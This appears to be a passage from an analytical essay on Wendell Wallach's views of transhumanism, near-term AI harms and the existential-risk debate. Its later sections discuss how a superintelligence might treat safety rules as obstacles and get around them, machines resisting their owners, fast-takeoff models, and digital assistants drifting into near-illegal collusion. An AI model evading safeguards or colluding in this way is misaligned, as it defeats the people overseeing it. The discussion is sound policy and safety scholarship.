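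It is unclear how much past failures should count when the technology has changed, and Wallach's own examples show that pessimists fail too. In the 2015 launch talk, he recalled scientists who insisted that adult stem cells could never become many other kinds of tissue, and later research proved them wrong. He also mentioned the Club of Rome's warnings of mass starvation, which failed to anticipate new high-yield grains. A critic of transhumanism in 2001 could have been wrong in the same way.

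How much a failed forecast counts against a new one depends partly on why it failed and whether that obstacle remains. Machine translation was poor for decades until a new method made it good, so the old failures stopped being relevant. Aging research has better tools than it had in 2003, but nobody has yet used them to rejuvenate an ordinary middle-aged mouse. Until somebody does, the missed deadlines are good evidence against the next deadline, but much weaker evidence that nobody will ever extend human life by decades.

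Wallach seems to accept something like this. He said in the same 2024 podcast that once-speculative technologies "are starting to be realized", and he included radical life extension among those arriving faster than the public can learn about them. This is hard to reconcile with his story about the conference. The two are consistent if he distrusts the dates but still wants people to discuss the consequences, which is also how he treats superintelligence.

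### Who gains, and who decides?

Wallach's moral objections are separate from his doubts about feasibility, and some apply only if the technology works. According to Pauwels, his book describes a genetically stratified future in which a select few use enhancements to pull further ahead of everyone else. Such a divide would require effective enhancements, but a moderately effective, very expensive treatment would be enough to create it, so this objection does not depend on the transhumanists' grander predictions.

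In the podcast, he said that the present course may be great for transhumanists who see their "technological utopias" taking shape, but is not healthy overall. He connects this with a wider worry about wealth and power, which also shapes his view of AI. He draws some of his evidence from medicine, noting in the launch talk that health care took up 17 percent of the American economy and that most analysts blamed medical technology for at least half of the rise in costs. He also warned that people who live longer will retire later, leaving fewer jobs for others.

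He is just as concerned about who makes the decisions. He fears that if the public doesn't understand a technology, the people with the most to gain from it will decide. He imagines a drug that raises the test scores of some children and asks whether parents would want it for theirs. He tells parents to ask hard questions before deciding, but he doesn't tell them to refuse.

Transhumanists have answers to these objections. The philosopher John Davis planned to argue at Yale that denying life extension to people who want it sentences them to an early death to protect a standard of living. That is a serious reply to worries about jobs and crowding, but a weaker one to the worry that only the rich will get the treatment. The transhumanists' best answer to that worry comes from an organization to which Wallach belongs.

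The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) announced Wallach's appointment as a fellow in January 2011, when he was writing a book about technologies that enhance human faculties (IEET, 2011). Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes had founded the institute in 2004, according to IEET's *2022 Progress Report 2023 Plans* (2022). Bostrom had also founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Hughes had been its secretary. In a letter to supporters published by IEET (2016), Hughes wrote that they had meant the institute to work alongside the association, and that they left "transhumanism" out of its name so that non-transhumanist thinkers could take part without the movement's stigma.

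The founders wanted people like Wallach, so the fellowship is poor evidence that he is a transhumanist. But he has kept up the connection. A later Carnegie Council biography still lists him as a fellow, and he has been a guest on the London Futurists podcast, whose co-host David Wood is on the institute's board and runs de Grey's foundation.

He also shares more of the institute's politics than his remark about utopias suggests. Hughes wants public funding for longevity research and universal health care, and the institute supports enhancement if it is safe and fairly distributed. Wallach could agree with most of that. He is much less likely to agree with the forecast on the institute's website that converging technologies will bring "unimaginable technological mastery of nature and ourselves" in the coming decades.

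## Which AI dangers does he take seriously, and where does he stand among existential-risk researchers?

Most of the AI dangers that worry Wallach do not require superintelligence. In a 2016 Carnegie Council interview, he talked much more about weapons, cars and jobs than about superintelligent machines.

### Dangers that need no superintelligence

Lethal autonomous weapons select their own targets and kill them. Wallach grants that they could save soldiers' lives, but he thinks this also makes wars easier to start, because a government that expects few casualties has less to fear from its own citizens. His example was the invasion of Iraq. Few of the invading soldiers died at first, but he thought the invasion led to a wider conflict that killed perhaps 300,000 people in Syria. The invasion did not depend on autonomous weapons, so the example shows only that a war can spread even when the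 invader expects few casualties.

He also fears "flash wars". In a flash crash, trading programs react to one another so fast that prices collapse before anyone understands why. Two countries' weapons might react to each other in the same way, and a thousand people could die in a battle that nobody ordered. This could happen even if the weapons weren't very intelligent, as long as they were fast and met enemy weapons that their makers could never test them against.

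Wallach supports a ban on weapons that kill without a human decision in real time. A commander's approval hours or weeks before the attack would not satisfy him. He worries that autonomous machines dilute human responsibility. If the commander did not choose the target and the programmer did not foresee it, it is hard to hold anyone to account. Self-driving cars raise a similar question. Wallach once proposed a dial that would let owners decide whom a car should protect in a crash. He gave up the idea because owners might wonder whether they were to blame for deaths that occurred when they were not driving, and might refuse to buy a car that would have prevented many other accidents.

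Wallach cited an Oxford study's estimate that machines could replace 47 percent of existing American jobs. The same method gave 69 percent for China and 75 percent for India. These estimates include jobs that machines could do, whether or not employers will automate them, and Wallach knew that new technology had so far created more jobs than it destroyed. But he believed that automation was already holding down wages, and that losing even a modest number of jobs in one year could cause panic. The president of a company that built box-moving robots told Wallach he was worried about the millions of people who do that work. Wallach doubted that this was the company's problem. He thought the work was inhuman and that societies would have to adopt machines that raise productivity, but that they must then decide how people will live if wages are no longer their main income.

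By the time of Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast, he was more concerned about concentrated power. He described "corporate capture", in which AI companies confuse legislators and help pay for their campaigns until the companies control what gets regulated. He hoped that openly available language models would make AI more democratic. He acknowledged the fear that they would also help bad actors, but he expected companies to use that argument to protect "ridiculous profits" for a century. The argument may still be sound even if companies profit from it.

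The last danger Wallach takes seriously is the rare but severe failure of a complex system, like the one at Three Mile Island. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report he edited for the Hastings Center in about 2018, he notes that such accidents occasionally happen even when nobody has done anything wrong. Testing is a poor defense against them. If a program failed badly once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. The report also describes how digital assistants could gradually cause trouble, starting by booking restaurants, then learning to arrange meetings with one another, and eventually coordinating their owners' stock purchases in ways that come close to illegal collusion.

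### The gathering, the grant and the workshops

In 2015 Wallach was an early signatory of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Norvig and Omohundro, whose chess robot Wallach had criticized three years earlier, also signed it. People with such different views could all sign because the letter only recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and didn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

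That January the institute brought 89 people together in Puerto Rico, mainly to discuss the safety of human-level AI. By Wallach's count, only three or four of them worked on ethics. He noticed that hardly anyone there studied machine ethics or accidents in complex systems, and concluded that the organizers either did not know this work or did not think it important. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for safety research during the meeting. Wallach applied for some of the money with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, and Gary Marchant later joined as a fourth chair.

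The grant paid for three workshops at the Hastings Center, beginning in the fall of 2015, each with 20 to 25 participants. Participants over the series included Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Facebook's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had cofounded.

Opinion among AI researchers had changed quickly. In 2009, a panel that Selman co-chaired for their professional association reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. In Puerto Rico, he said that most AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence. Wallach's doubts in 2012 were therefore close to expert opinion three years earlier.

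At one workshop, Russell asked whether people would want work on control to begin now even if superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of arriving within fifty years. Everyone agreed to take the possibility seriously. Wallach applauds this part of the existential-risk case. Russell's question shows that somebody should do the work, but, as Wallach and his contributors point out, it does not establish how much money the work deserves. They noted that considerable funding was already going to it.

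Participants also disagreed about whether work on present-day AI would help. Some of those worried about superintelligence thought it wouldn't, because a superintelligence could get around any safeguard that conflicted with its goals. Others replied that advanced AI would develop from whatever solved nearer problems. For example, they said that if nobody could explain how deep learning reaches its results, people should refuse to use it for critical decisions, and later systems might then use a different method. Deep learning did become the basis of later systems, so studying it early was worthwhile, although companies did not wait until they could explain it.

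The report makes three recommendations, none of which would limit how capable AI becomes. The first is that governments, companies and research laboratories hold an international congress on AI governance by November 2019, to set up a body that would monitor AI and look for gaps in oversight. This body would rely mainly on standards and other "soft law", and turn to legislation where these were not enough. The second is that universities train more people who understand both AI and ethics, and that funders support as many approaches to value alignment and machine ethics as possible. The third is a series of detailed studies of AI in particular sectors, starting with health care.

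The congress's planners met in September 2018, but the date they chose fell a few months after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the congress shrank to a small event. In 2024 Wallach said he could not tell whether the large countries would cooperate. He had heard both American and Chinese officials call for strong international governance, but what they did in private made him doubt that they meant it.

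### Value alignment and machine ethics

Wallach disagreed with the computer scientists mainly about method. He recalled in the podcast that they concentrated on the singularity and technical solutions, while the philosophers thought society would have to manage much of the problem. Then value alignment became a buzzword among AI researchers and "pushed all the philosophers aside, at least for a while".

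This is partly a complaint about credit, since machine ethics was about ten years old and few AI researchers had heard of it. But the two sides also disagreed about substance, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor explains in the Hastings report. Researchers on value alignment favored inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and infers the goals that would explain it. Vallor's first objection is that people often behave badly, so someone would have to choose carefully whom the program observes. Her second is that behavior does not reveal the reasons behind it. For example, people usually put freedom ahead of safety, which is why the state can't lock up just anyone for their own good, but seat-belt laws put safety first. People can explain why these cases differ, while a program that has learned only the pattern may go wrong in a new case.

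Supporters of value alignment reply that misreading what people want is the failure they are trying to prevent. They also consider the philosophers' alternative dangerous, because a machine that reasons about ethics for itself may reach conclusions people would reject.

Wallach was closer to the alignment researchers than his complaint suggests. In *Moral Machines*, he and Allen proposed that a machine might do best by learning good character from experience, though no learning program of the time could do this. He hoped the workshops would show whether deep learning had changed that. By 2024 he thought people working on alignment were bringing ethics back in as they reached practical projects. He called language models' record on basic moral decisions "pretty mixed" and wanted a person to review their decisions.

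Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), writing for MIRI in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reject machine ethics of Wallach's kind for another reason. They cite *Moral Machines* on the simple problem that a machine with a rule against harming people has no good option when everything it could do harms someone. They then imagine an immensely powerful genie that enforces any moral theory exactly as its owner words it. Told to minimize suffering, the genie kills everyone painlessly. If it must satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easiest. Extra rules would not help, they argue, because a superintelligence would treat them as obstacles and find a way around them.

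Muehlhauser and Helm also think it unsafe to let a superintelligence learn ethics from examples. They quote a possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognize shadows. A superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training, where such a mistake could be disastrous. They would prefer a machine that pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but they admit that nobody knows whose values to start from or how to calculate the result.

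Their objections depend on the machine's power. If a robot that delivers medicine mishandles a patient's refusal to take it, the harm is limited and someone can correct the robot. So whether machine ethics is good enough depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, which Wallach doubts. The perfectly literal genie also looks less realistic than it did in 2012, because language models usually understand what an instruction is meant to achieve. The tank story is still relevant, since a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

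Most of the dangers Wallach describes would remain even if AI were perfectly aligned with human values. A weapon that works as its government intends can still take part in a flash war, and a robot that does what its owner wants can still take somebody's job. This is the best argument for his view that society must manage much of the problem. But laws and standards may not be enough to control a machine that resists its owners, which is the case that most worries MIRI.

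### Would there be time to stop?

Wallach hopes that society could stop at some stage before superintelligence, but an intelligence explosion could happen too fast for that, and nobody may be willing to stop while competing with others.

Bostrom makes the best-known case for a fast explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the rate at which an AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. At first people supply the effort. After a "crossover point" the AI does most of the work, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence, growth is exponential when the difficulty stays the same and linear when the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence.

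Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, says Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff but thinks a fast or moderate one deserves serious attention. Brundage also reports several objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills and that innovation is spread across many groups, so no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding, a rough measure of effort, makes technology advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI progress might stall because problems become exponentially harder. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

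If Bostrom is right about how fast AI could improve, Wallach's institutions are much too slow. In the Bostrom model that Thorstad criticizes, intelligence approaches infinity in 18 months, which is about the time between the planning meeting for Wallach's congress and its scheduled date. So far, though, AI has advanced in stages, with months between generations of models.

Competition has been a bigger obstacle in practice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. Russell and Selman signed. Wallach is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories, but he may still have signed, as more than 27,000 people had by May. The laboratories carried on. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian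 (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping.

This was the kind of choice Wallach has in mind, and thousands of people recognized it in time but had no power to enforce it. The letter noted that society has paused other technologies, including human cloning and changes to genes that children inherit. These examples only partly support Wallach, because few companies were competing to clone people and no government expected clones to give it a military advantage.

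Later proposals have come closer to his idea. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's 2025 statement in full. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed it, and he now says AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Wallach resists this kind of assumption.

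Wallach's latest known statement on AI risk, the June 2024 podcast, predates both proposals. The institute's ban would address his fear of corporate capture, because companies could not proceed without public consent. It would also reduce competitive pressure, which the 2023 letter failed to do, but only if every leading laboratory had to obey the ban.

However, the ban applies only to superintelligence, whereas Wallach expects several earlier stages at which society could stop. A laboratory on the verge of building superintelligence might also have the most to gain from breaking the ban.

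### Between Bostrom and his critics

Bostrom calls guiding AI toward a safe and beneficial outcome the "essential task of our age". Brundage is not sure that it is, but he thinks Bostrom's book shows that nobody can go on ignoring the subject. Wallach's position is similar. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine need not be kind. Wallach's doubt about whether engineers can give machines empathy strengthens Bostrom's case. If they can't, and superintelligence arrives despite Wallach's skepticism, it would be especially dangerous.

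Wallach and Bostrom also have opposite strengths. Brundage finds Bostrom rigorous on how to design a safe machine but vague about what society should do. For example, Bostrom wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gives little guidance on which are which. Wallach's coordinating committees are meant to help with such decisions, though he offers much less on how to control a superintelligence if somebody builds one.

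Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want people to pay less attention to extinction and more to how AI is built into society, because any future disaster would have to develop from those conditions.

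Wallach shares their concern about corporate power, but their criticism does not fit all of the existential-risk literature. Some of the papers they reviewed link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, but Muehlhauser and Helm say that a superintelligence need not be conscious to pursue its goals effectively. The review also leaves out books and blogs, where its authors acknowledge that much of the debate takes place, and their search ended in September 2024.

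Bareis and colleagues also describe critics' fear that talk of losing control of AI draws money and attention away from present harms. Wallach's experience only partly supports this fear. He dislikes the Terminator pictures, but his workshops were funded because of worries about superintelligence, and most of their recommendations were for better oversight of AI already in use.
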